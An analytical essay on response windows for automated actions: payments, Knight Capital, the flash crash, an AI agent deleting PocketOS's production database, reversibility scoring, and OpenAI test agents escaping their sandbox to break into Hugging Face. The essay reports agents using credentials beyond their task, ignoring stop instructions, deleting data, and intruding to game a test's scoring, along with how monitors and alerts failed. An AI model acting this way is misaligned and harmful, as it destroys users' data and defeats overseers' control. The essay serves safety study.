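
The European Union requires a check before the payment because there is so little time to act afterwards. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the name the payer enters with the name on the recipient's account before the payer can authorise the transfer. If the names do not match, the bank warns the payer that the money may go to somebody else. If they almost match, perhaps because of an accent or a different spelling, the bank shows the payer the name on the account.

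The check is free and quick, and its main drawback for honest payers is an occasional confusing warning. But it is weak, because the payer can ignore the warning and a thief who uses an account in his own name will pass the check. A bank that has done the check properly is not liable if the money goes to the wrong account. Businesses that submit many payments together can opt out. A company that lets an agent pay its bills in batches should probably keep the check, and should make sure that the warnings reach a person, or a program that stops the payment.

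The EU also had to change how banks comply with sanctions. Many banks used to check both parties to every transfer against a list of people whose assets the EU has frozen. These checks flagged a great many payments, most of them harmless, and banks rejected them because nobody could review them within ten seconds. The regulation now requires banks to check their own customers against the list at least once a day and whenever it changes, and to stop checking during each instant payment.

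This case matters for the machine-speed view. The payments had become too fast for people to review, so the EU moved the check to a time when no payment was waiting for the result, instead of asking banks for a reviewer that could decide in ten seconds. This was possible because the list changes far less often than people send money. Banks cannot do a check a day in advance if it depends on the details of a single payment, such as whether the amount is plausible.

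### Agents that hold the money

Lobstar Wilde is the clearest public example of an AI agent losing money by mistake. On 20 February 2026, an OpenAI employee gave his agent of that name a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000 and an account on the social network X, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent a share of the proceeds to its wallet. An X user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed four SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, for treatment. The agent sent him its entire holding of the new token, worth about $250,000 on paper.

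Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* attributes the size of the gift to an error. The agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000. There were so few buyers that the recipient reportedly raised only about $40,000. The loss was therefore much smaller than the headline figure, and strangers had given the agent the tokens it lost.

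A spending limit would have kept the tokens in the wallet, whereas an alarm after the transfer would not have brought them back. At the same token price, the intended gift was worth about $250, so a limit of $1,000 per transfer would have allowed it and blocked the transfer the agent actually made. A limit on the amount does not resolve whether the agent should have given anything to a stranger with an implausible story.

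If the only limit is on the size of each payment, the total an agent can send before it is stopped depends on how fast it pays. Suppose an agent can send up to €100 at a time and its overseers need half an hour to stop it. If it goes wrong and pays €100 every ten seconds, it sends €18,000 before they stop it. If it pays every second, it sends €180,000. With a limit of €1,000 a day, it sends €1,000 at either speed, or €2,000 if the half hour includes midnight.

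Bank customers in the European Union already have a right to such limits for instant payments. They can ask their bank to cap the amount per payment or per day, and the bank must refuse any instant payment above the cap. Banks must also let customers change the cap at any time before they place a payment order. This is reasonable for a person who wants to buy a car on a Sunday, but an agent with full access to the user's account could raise the cap and pay a moment later. The cap therefore protects the user only if changing it requires something the agent doesn't have, such as a code from the user's phone.

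Several companies have designed payment protocols that set out how an agent proves it may spend someone's money. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase and price with a digital signature. If they will be away, they sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. Under this protocol, a merchant can receive a payment token that works only for that merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time.

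These designs let users approve and limit payments, but reversing a payment still depends on the system that moves the money. If the agent pays by card, the user can ask for a refund or dispute the charge, and the signed record may help establish what the user had allowed. The record may also count against a user who signed overly broad conditions.

Coinbase's x402 protocol, released in 2025, lets programs pay for web services directly, typically with digital tokens tied to the dollar. The agent signs a short-lived authorisation for a particular amount and recipient. Once the payment has gone through on the blockchain, the agent's owner depends on the seller for a refund, and few people would bother to ask for one over a fraction of a cent. If an agent will make millions of such payments, its owner needs to set a limit on the total in the wallet before the agent starts spending.

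## Automated trading: Knight Capital in 2012 and the flash crash of 2010

Stock traders gave programs control of large sums long before anyone gave AI agents access to money. Two of the best-documented failures are the runaway orders of the broker Knight Capital in August 2012 and the "flash crash" of May 2010. The programs involved were conventional software that followed fixed instructions, not AI agents, but they are a hard test of the claim because they traded in milliseconds while the people watching them needed minutes to react.

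### One missed server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

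In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so the kind of customer order that worked properly on seven servers started the old function on the eighth. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

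When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the router began to fill the same orders over and over. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million.

That is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. In the New York Times, Popper (2012) calculated "$10 million a minute" from Knight's first estimate of $440 million, and reported that Knight took this loss when it sold the shares it had bought by accident. The rate is therefore an average calculated afterwards. While the router was running, Knight was accumulating positions, and the loss on them depended on the prices at which it could later close them.

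### The emails before the opening

At about 8:01 that morning, another of Knight's systems had begun to send automatic emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. A separate set of orders, for pre-market trading, had triggered the emails, but the cause was the same faulty installation.

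The first email arrived 89 minutes before the first bad trade. If an engineer had needed 45 minutes to trace the error and another 15 to take the server out of service, somebody would have had to read the emails by 8:30, a deadline that people could meet. The exchange's opening hour set that deadline, so the engineer would have had the same amount of time even if the router, which later made almost 1,500 trades a second, had been ten times as fast.

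The SEC adds that a second technician could have found the missed server when Knight installed the code, which would have prevented the losses without anyone having to react on the day.

This reading is a little generous to Knight, because the company had not designed the emails as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. A message that an obsolete function is disabled also sounds like good news. Knight had no monitoring that used the emails, so by the strict definition its window opened only when the trading began. To gain the 89 minutes, it needed to send the messages to someone whose job was to investigate them.

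### The 45 minutes after it

Once the market opened, how fast Knight lost money depended on how fast its software traded. The loss averaged $115 per trade. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one trade every ten seconds, would have entered 270 trades in 45 minutes and lost about $31,000.

Most of the delay came after Knight's staff had noticed a problem. Senior employees saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened. But that account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits for each account and lagged when trading was heavy.

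The technology team then looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Most of the response time therefore went on deciding what to do. If Knight had told its staff to disconnect first and investigate later, and they had done so in five minutes, the loss at the average rate would have been $51 million, or $409 million less. The true rate probably rose after the failed repair, in which case the first five minutes cost less than $51 million and disconnecting then would have saved even more. An automatic stop after one second, faster than staff could have acted, would have prevented almost all of the remaining loss.

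A simple automatic check would have been enough. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, a rate at which they would have passed the limit within a second. The SEC also suggests comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it, which a program could do just by counting.

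### A pause of five seconds

On 6 May 2010, worries about European government debt had already pushed US share prices down. Shortly after 2:30 in the afternoon, they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now). Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) focuses particularly on the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose price follows an index of large US companies.

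One trader sold these contracts from about 2:32 to 2:51, accounting for 9% of the trading on average, and kept selling as the price recovered. By 2:45 sell orders far outnumbered buy orders, and some active traders had partly withdrawn.

At 2:45:28 CME, the exchange that runs this market, automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Its "stop logic" guards against a chain reaction of *stop-loss orders*, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The stop logic pauses trading when the last price would trigger a chain of these orders that moved the price outside a preset range, which was six index points either way for the E-mini. After the pause, the price rebounded.

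No person could have foreseen the chain reaction and stopped it in time. The stop logic worked as a kind of blocking review because it acted before the exchange executed the stop-loss orders.

How long a trading pause must last depends on how fast the participants who need to respond can do so, and five seconds could be enough because many of them were machines. According to IFM (2011), traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any. Further sales could not push the price down while new buy orders arrived. A trading program that reacts in a millisecond could reconsider its orders thousands of times in five seconds.

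*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, hints that a few seconds make a difference to high-frequency traders. Over the three days before the crash, these traders tended to trade in the direction of a price move for the first five seconds and against it after ten. This pattern comes from ordinary trading, so it doesn't prove that the same thing happened during the pause.

IFM notes that the pause came exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day, and the price might have rebounded anyway. I find it plausible that the pause ended the fall, but the evidence is largely the timing of one event.

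The pause also covered only the futures. Trading in individual shares continued, and about 14% of securities fell further than the market as a whole, some to a single cent. Some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers had entered only to satisfy a rule and never expected to trade at. These trades were still happening after 2:50, several minutes after the futures had started to recover.

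The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some shares that afternoon while other exchanges traded as usual. The two agencies reported disagreement about the effect. The slowdown may have given buyers time to arrive, or it may have sent impatient sellers to exchanges with fewer buyers. Pausing activity in one place can make things worse if the activity can move elsewhere.

### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

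People who did nothing during the flash crash lost little, because prices soon recovered. Those who sold near the bottom could get their money back only if an exchange cancelled the trade. The exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

Suppose an investor owned 100 shares that had traded at $40 at 2:40. If a stop-loss order sold them at $16, the exchange cancelled the sale and the investor got the shares back. If it sold them at $17, the sale stood and the investor was $2,300 worse off than at 2:40.

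A sharp line like this lets traders know quickly which trades will stand, even if it looks unfair. A buyer who paid $16 may have resold the shares at $35 a minute later, and if his purchase is then cancelled, he has sold shares he no longer owns. In September 2010 the SEC approved trial rules that, according to the Federal Register (2012), set clearer standards and gave exchanges less discretion to cancel erroneous trades.

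These rules gave Knight little help in 2012. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak report in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that shares of a small company, Wizzard Software, rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before. The NYSE cancelled trades in Wizzard and five other stocks, but only beyond certain prices. For Wizzard, the limit was $4.68, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. If Knight bought a share at $4.60, almost a third above the previous close, the trade stood.

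Knight's trades were plainly mistakes, but unlike a duplicate bank payment, they could be undone only on the basis of their price. Most of them therefore had no undo period.

### Limits before an order and pauses after it

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and Knight had to comply with the main requirements from July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls designed to keep erroneous orders out of the market. These controls must also reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit (rule text published by Nasdaq). Surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades (rule text on govinfo).

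Knight's case was the first that the SEC (2013) brought under this rule, and it ended with a $12 million penalty. Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were adequate. But in that review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

As with an agent's payments, a limit on Knight's total trading would have worked however fast the program traded. A limit on each order would probably have done nothing, because Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares and each looked ordinary. The total also has to include orders that a program has sent but the exchange has not yet filled, which Knight's position limits left out. Otherwise, a fast program could send far more orders than the limit allows before the first trades are counted.

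The other safeguards mostly react to prices. In May 2010 the SEC described plans to pause trading for five minutes in any stock whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. This is sixty times as long as the futures pause, which makes sense if the pause is meant for people as well as programs. Such pauses were in force when Knight's router failed. In a statement published by CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's news service, Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, credited them with limiting the impact.

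Pauses in individual stocks could do little for Knight. The SEC links its trading to price moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks involved, and a pause in one stock did not stop the router from trading the others. In 2013 the exchanges began to replace these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a stock's recent price and lead to a pause if the price stays at the edge of the band.

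A fall in a whole index triggers a market-wide trading pause. On 6 May 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which the crash did not quite reach. In 2013 exchanges lowered the first threshold to 7% and switched to the broader S&P 500 index.

| Safeguard | When it acts | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit under the market access rule | Before an order reaches the market | Total exposure, or signs of an error |
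| Price band | Before a trade | A price too far from recent ones |
| CME's stop logic | After a price move, before the chain reaction | Stop-loss orders that would move the price too far |
| Single-stock pause | After a price move | A large move in one stock |
| Market-wide pause | After a price move | A large fall in an index |
| Cancellation | After a trade | A price beyond a set limit |

### Choosing a deadline

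Knight had a single deadline, 9:30 on the day of its failure, and people could have met it. After that, each of the 4 million trades became irreversible at its own time, usually the moment it went through.

Knight could still have set a deadline for stopping the router, based on the loss it could bear. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, which cost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm survived. To limit the August 2012 loss to the same amount, Knight would have had to stop the router within about 44 seconds. If the router had lost money at a tenth of the rate, Knight would have had more than seven minutes, long enough for a person with clear instructions to disconnect it.

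## Deleting databases and changing cloud infrastructure

After an agent deletes stored data, the chance of recovering it depends largely on whether the storage system erases data at once or only hides it for a while. Somebody usually made that choice long before the agent started using the system. Similarly, an exchange's rules determine whether anyone can cancel a trade that a program made by mistake.

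PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers rely on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The next day, founder Jer Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and that the backups were lost with the database.

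### The steps before the deletion

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Crane's account describes several earlier steps that a person or program could have noticed or blocked.

| Step | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|
| The agent's login details did not match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume | Approval of its new plan |
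| It looked for another credential and found one in a file unrelated to its task | An alert when it opens files that hold credentials |
| It used that credential, a token that Crane had created for managing web domains | A token that permits only domain commands |
| It told Railway to delete the volume | A check or delay at Railway |

Crane gives no times for the first three steps, and it is unclear whether the nine seconds include them. He also doesn't mention any monitoring of them, so by the strict definition the window for reacting opened only with the deletion.

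An alarm at the first three steps might not have prevented the deletion, because a faster agent leaves less time to respond. A token that cannot delete anything protects the data however fast the agent is. Crane complains that Railway's tokens all have unlimited power, but in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower types and explains that this token had the broadest access available. Both are partly right. According to The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, customers could limit where a token worked but not what it did there, so a token for managing production domains could also delete production data.

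The agent had written instructions against destructive commands. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and describes an earlier case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The user's agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. An overseer who types an instruction within a second may therefore still fail to stop the agent.

When asked for an explanation, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, but confusion about the environment is a plausible cause. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake in July, when it took a production environment for a test one. An agent that makes this mistake won't follow a rule to ask before deleting production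 data, because it has misidentified the data as non-production. The storage system is a better place for the check, since it can record which volumes are in production.

Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, probably would not stop an agent, because an agent that can find a volume's identifier can usually find its name too. A code sent to the owner's phone would work as long as the agent cannot read the phone's messages.

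### What Railway recovered, and when

Reports of the damage differ mainly because people wrote them at different times. When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the newest backup he had been able to restore was three months old. Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

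Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows it with Monday's date, probably because of time zones. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" again. The backups had looked unavailable in Railway's dashboard, but Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of fires or hardware failures.

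The deletion was therefore reversible for about two days, while Crane had good reason to fear it was permanent. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Yet Crane had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes a reply from Cooper. If the episode lasted 48 hours, the alert and the restoration took up less than 2% of it. A monitor that noticed the deletion instantly would have saved at most ten minutes, whereas a contract that guaranteed Crane a competent answer within an hour would have cut the outage to less than two hours.

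Other customers cannot count on the same help. *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance* (nouvic, 2026) describes another loss at around the same time, of a database with more than 200 users. That customer had not set up backups and was told that Railway offers no snapshots of its infrastructure. In another support thread, Railway's automated reply was that the company does not restore data lost through a customer's own action, even for a fee. Abdelwahab, however, writes that the off-site copies exist whether or not a customer has set up backups.

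Both can be true, since a provider may hold a copy without offering to restore it. When calculating how long it has to undo a deletion, a customer should count only copies that it can restore itself or that a contract obliges the provider to restore. Waghmare and Sufi require this authority to restore, and Crane didn't have it.

Some deletions have turned out worse. In the case Antipov reports, backups saved only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a television production's server reportedly wiped a finished season weeks before its release, and the show could not air.

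### Turning seconds into days

Until that week in April, a customer or its agent had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume in Railway's dashboard. If they deleted the volume through the programming interface instead, Railway erased it immediately, with no way to undo it.

The dashboard used *soft deletion*, which marks data as deleted and hides it but erases it only after a set period, so the user can restore it until then. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to its programming interface. That adds 48 hours to the externally paced time, so even if an agent needed a tenth of a second instead of nine seconds, its owner would still have two days to restore the data.

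*Revisable by Design* argues that how hard an action is to undo depends on the tools available, not on the agent's skill. A better planner cannot restore unique data that has no backup, but a provider can make the same deletion harmless by adding an undo function. Railway's change fits this argument well because it made an irreversible command reversible without altering the agent.

An undo period protects data only if it applies to every command that can destroy the data. In *Production Data Loss*, a Railway support thread, a customer learns that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period but that nobody can recover a wiped one. If an agent's credentials allow both commands, the customer has to plan as if there were no undo period. The same applies if the agent can empty the "recently deleted" folder or shorten the undo period.

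Even a 48-hour recovery window may be too short. Suppose a company's staff work from nine to five on weekdays. If an agent deletes data between five on Friday afternoon and nine on Saturday morning, the data will be permanently gone before anyone returns on Monday. Those 16 hours are almost a tenth of the week, so if the agent works around the clock and makes mistakes at random times, about one in ten of its mistaken deletions will become permanent before staff can undo them. With a 72-hour window, staff would always have at least eight working hours to undo a deletion, unless Monday were a holiday.

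Staff also have to notice the deletion. PocketOS's customers noticed when the live database disappeared, but an archive that a company opens once a year could disappear for good without anyone noticing. Sending the owner a message about each pending deletion helps, provided the agent cannot delete the message.

Encryption keys need particular care because deleting one can destroy many copies of the data at once. If a company encrypts its database and all its backups with the same key, none of them is readable without it. A provider can guard against this by waiting, say, a week before it erases a key. Ideally it also disables the key for that week, so that programs that depend on it fail immediately and people complain while the provider can still restore it. If the key kept working until the last day, people might not notice the planned deletion in time.

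An undo period also has drawbacks. The provider has to store data that its customer no longer wants, and people who ask a company to erase their personal data have to wait longer. For most business data, these drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of having two days to correct a mistake.

### How long a backup protects against mistakes

Backups let people undo damage that soft deletion doesn't cover, such as an agent filling a customer database with wrong addresses. But they restore the data only as it was at the last backup before the mistake, and providers delete old backups.

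Railway's *Backups* offers daily, weekly and monthly schedules. Daily backups last six days, which sounds like a window of six days but may be only five. If the agent makes its mistake just before the next backup, the latest good copy is already a day old. In general, if the system makes a backup every I days and keeps it for K days, people can rely on having

K − I

days to notice the mistake and restore the data.

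| Schedule | Kept for | Guaranteed time to restore | Most work lost from before the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| Weekly (every 7 days) | 27 days | 20 days | 7 days |
| Monthly (every 30 days) | 89 days | 59 days | 30 days |

A company that uses all three has at least 59 days, but the remedy gets worse the longer it waits. If staff notice the wrong addresses after three days, they can restore a copy made at most a day before the mistake. After 40 days, they may have to use one made a month before it. Simply restoring that copy would also discard everything people had entered in the 40 days since the mistake.

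All this assumes that the backups survive the mistake. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". A backup stored in the same volume helps if the agent damages a table, but it is lost if the agent deletes the volume.

Copies in several places can also disappear together. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund with $124 billion in assets. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) explains that replication across regions did not prevent the loss, and that the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company. Replication protects against a fire in one data centre by copying every change to the others, but those changes include deletions, so faster replication leaves less time to intervene.

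In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. A PocketOS customer's bookings may therefore depend on Google's dispute procedures, which the customer has probably never heard of. A separate backup should be with another provider, or at least under another account, and the agent should have no credentials that can delete it.

### Undoing a change that others have built on

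Restoring a backup can be the wrong remedy because it erases whatever was recorded after the backup was made. Suppose an agent wrongly alters 500 bookings, and customers make 20 new ones an hour. If the company restores last night's snapshot an hour after the mistake, it repairs 500 bookings and loses 20, plus any made between the snapshot and the mistake. After 25 hours, restoring the same snapshot would lose at least as many bookings as it repaired, so it would no longer help even though the snapshot is intact.

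This problem is smaller when the agent deletes everything, because customers cannot add bookings to a database that is gone. But by the time Railway found the newer data, PocketOS was already using its three-month-old backup, and the rental firms were rebuilding their bookings by hand. Replacing that backup with the recovered data would have erased their work. Abdelwahab's account does not cover how the two sets of data were combined.

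Waghmare and Sufi tested three methods of undoing an agent's edit to a file. One restored the whole file, which erased a colleague's later work. A more careful one restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, and otherwise left everything as it was, including the agent's mistake. The third compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, but it too left the decision to a person if the colleague had changed the same line.

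An undo command can even remove the wrong change. Waghmare and Sufi also tested Git, a program that keeps successive versions of software code. They had an agent save a version, added a colleague's version on top, and then ran the usual command to go back one version. This removed the colleague's version from the project's history instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. A simple check that the agent's version was still the latest would have prevented this.

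The most successful database undo was also the most selective. The researchers had saved the earlier value of one entry, and their command restored it only if the entry still held what the agent had written. This worked even when somebody had since changed another entry. If somebody had changed the same entry, the command left the newer value in place.

These were small tests on files and databases that Waghmare and Sufi made for the purpose, with changes made one at a time. They don't show how often a restoration destroys later work in practice. Because it can do so, an overseer who can undo changes only by restoring a whole snapshot should set a deadline shorter than the life of the snapshot, especially if many people use the data.

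### Classes and scores for reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi designed their five classes so that agents take such differences into account before they act. Each class has a suggested rule. The counts cover the 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi sorted, from 20 servers that connect agents to services such as databases and browsers.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on the outside world | 333 | Act |
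| R1 | Exactly restorable | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action can compensate at a known cost | 18 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 | Never act alone |

Since these are unvalidated draft labels for a selection of tools, the counts do not show how often agents take irreversible actions.

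The PocketOS deletion shows why it is hard to give a deletion a fixed label. On Saturday it looked like R4 to Crane. Once Railway found its off-site copy, R3 fitted better, because recovery depended on somebody outside his company. Railway now waits 48 hours before making a deletion permanent, so a customer who undoes it before any outsider has acted on the missing data could argue for R1. After 48 hours, the same deletion would be R4 again if there were no usable backup.

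Tool makers already supply simpler labels through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, which lets them mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these marks with their own labels for 481 tools. Under their policy, the two sets of labels led to different decisions about whether 61 of the tools needed approval. Based on the makers' marks, 20 tools would have run without approval that the new labels required, and 41 would have needed approval that the new labels did not require. The new labels are drafts, so these differences can't be counted as errors by the makers.

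Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. For each tool, a person writes down in advance which other tool could reverse it, and how confident they are that this works. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action. A step that reverses the change exactly receives its full confidence weight w. If the step works only under some condition, it gets w when the condition holds and otherwise 0. A step that only compensates for the change receives

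w × (1 − loss)

where the loss might represent a cancellation fee. If the action has no remedy, or has effects outside the system, the score is 0.

POLAR uses the lowest score in the sequence as the score for the whole sequence, and blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Suppose undoing a booking takes three steps, which score 1, 0.95 and 0.7. Their average of 0.88 would pass, but POLAR uses 0.7 and blocks the booking. This is sensible because the first two steps are little use if the third fails.

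Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, compared with agents without a safeguard. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks with POLAR, but the score of the model that had done best without it fell from 0.66 to 0.54. A lower score may mean that POLAR blocked useful actions. The task score does not directly measure harm, so a higher score does not prove that POLAR prevented damage.

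Like Partnership on AI's three factors, the score omits how long the remedy remains available. A deletion that people can undo for ten minutes could receive the same score as one they can undo for two days.

### Reversing a setting after the damage

A company can usually reverse a change to a configuration setting in seconds, but by then the change may have had effects that nobody can undo.

On 30 March 2026, a Railway update switched on caching for websites whose owners had switched it off. With caching, servers around the world keep copies of a page and show them to later visitors. This speeds up a public page, but if the page contains a logged-in customer's private details, the next visitor may see them. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, 2026), the update affected about 0.05% of domains for 52 minutes.

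According to Cooper, Railway identified the problem within 32 minutes, reversed the update and deleted the stored copies worldwide. Without the deletion, the servers could have kept showing the private pages they had already stored. Neither step could undo the disclosure of any pages that strangers had already read.

This harm accumulated at a rate that depended on visitors, so a quicker response would have reduced it, but a faster agent making the same change would not have increased it.

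Companies can limit such damage by first applying a change to a small share of their systems. How much this helps depends on how they find mistakes. Suppose private pages leak at a steady rate, detection takes 32 minutes and repair takes another 20. If Railway had updated only a tenth of the affected domains, and an automatic test had still detected the problem after 32 minutes, a tenth as many pages would have leaked.

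If Railway had relied on complaints from visitors, it would have taken longer to notice the problem with the smaller release, because a tenth as many leaks would produce a tenth as many complaints. On average, the first complaint would have come after 320 minutes instead of 32, and as many pages would have leaked by then as with the full update. The smaller release would have reduced the leaks only during the 20 minutes of repair, which would have cut the total by about a third.

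## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, with some of its usual safeguards turned off, when they escaped their isolated environment. Unlike the deletion at PocketOS, which took seconds, the intrusion took days and many steps, so OpenAI and Hugging Face had several chances to stop it.

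The agents broke in to cheat on their test. The test required each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program, which was probably impossible for many of them. According to the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scoring worked so they could fake a pass. They believed a scorer would read the record of their work to check their method. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

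### The signals and the intrusion

Most of the dates come from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents using the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 before |
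| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and a second alert follows | 7 to 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations | 4 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 3 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and copy private data | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it | 5 after |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the runs | 8 after |
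| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | 9 after |

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public announcement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

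### Alerts that people saw

Of the three parts of response time (flagging, deciding and stopping), deciding was the one that mainly failed before the intrusion.

On 27 June, responders traced flagged suspicious activity to a run of the hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and the agents continued until the service broke down a week later.

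OpenAI reacted faster to the outage. It opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July (all times are UTC) and had a rebuilt service running by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. It also fixed the flaw it had found and removed the agents' shared credentials. But after the evaluations resumed on 7 July, agents reached the internet by another route at 00:06.

OpenAI could have waited before deciding whether to resume the evaluations. While they were stopped, another week of investigation would have delayed its research but given the agents no extra time to act. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But another team had seen agents using it in May, and the responders had identified it on 27 June. A faster alarm would not have helped if the people deciding whether to resume never heard what their colleagues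 had found.

After 8 July, the flagging also failed. OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert for the eleven and a half days between the agents' return to the internet and 12:03 on 19 July, when an alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI took too long that day to decide to stop the runs and to stop them. It began stopping them at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. By 14:43, agents had read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of its cloud services. A response within an hour of the alert would have prevented this. OpenAI took even longer to shut down every version of the model behind most of the activity. It reported all versions shut down by 23 July, then found another and shut it down on 29 July.

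OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is plenty of time for a response that takes an hour. But OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it had learned about this incident, so a test on the same incident shows little about how well the monitors would catch a different one.

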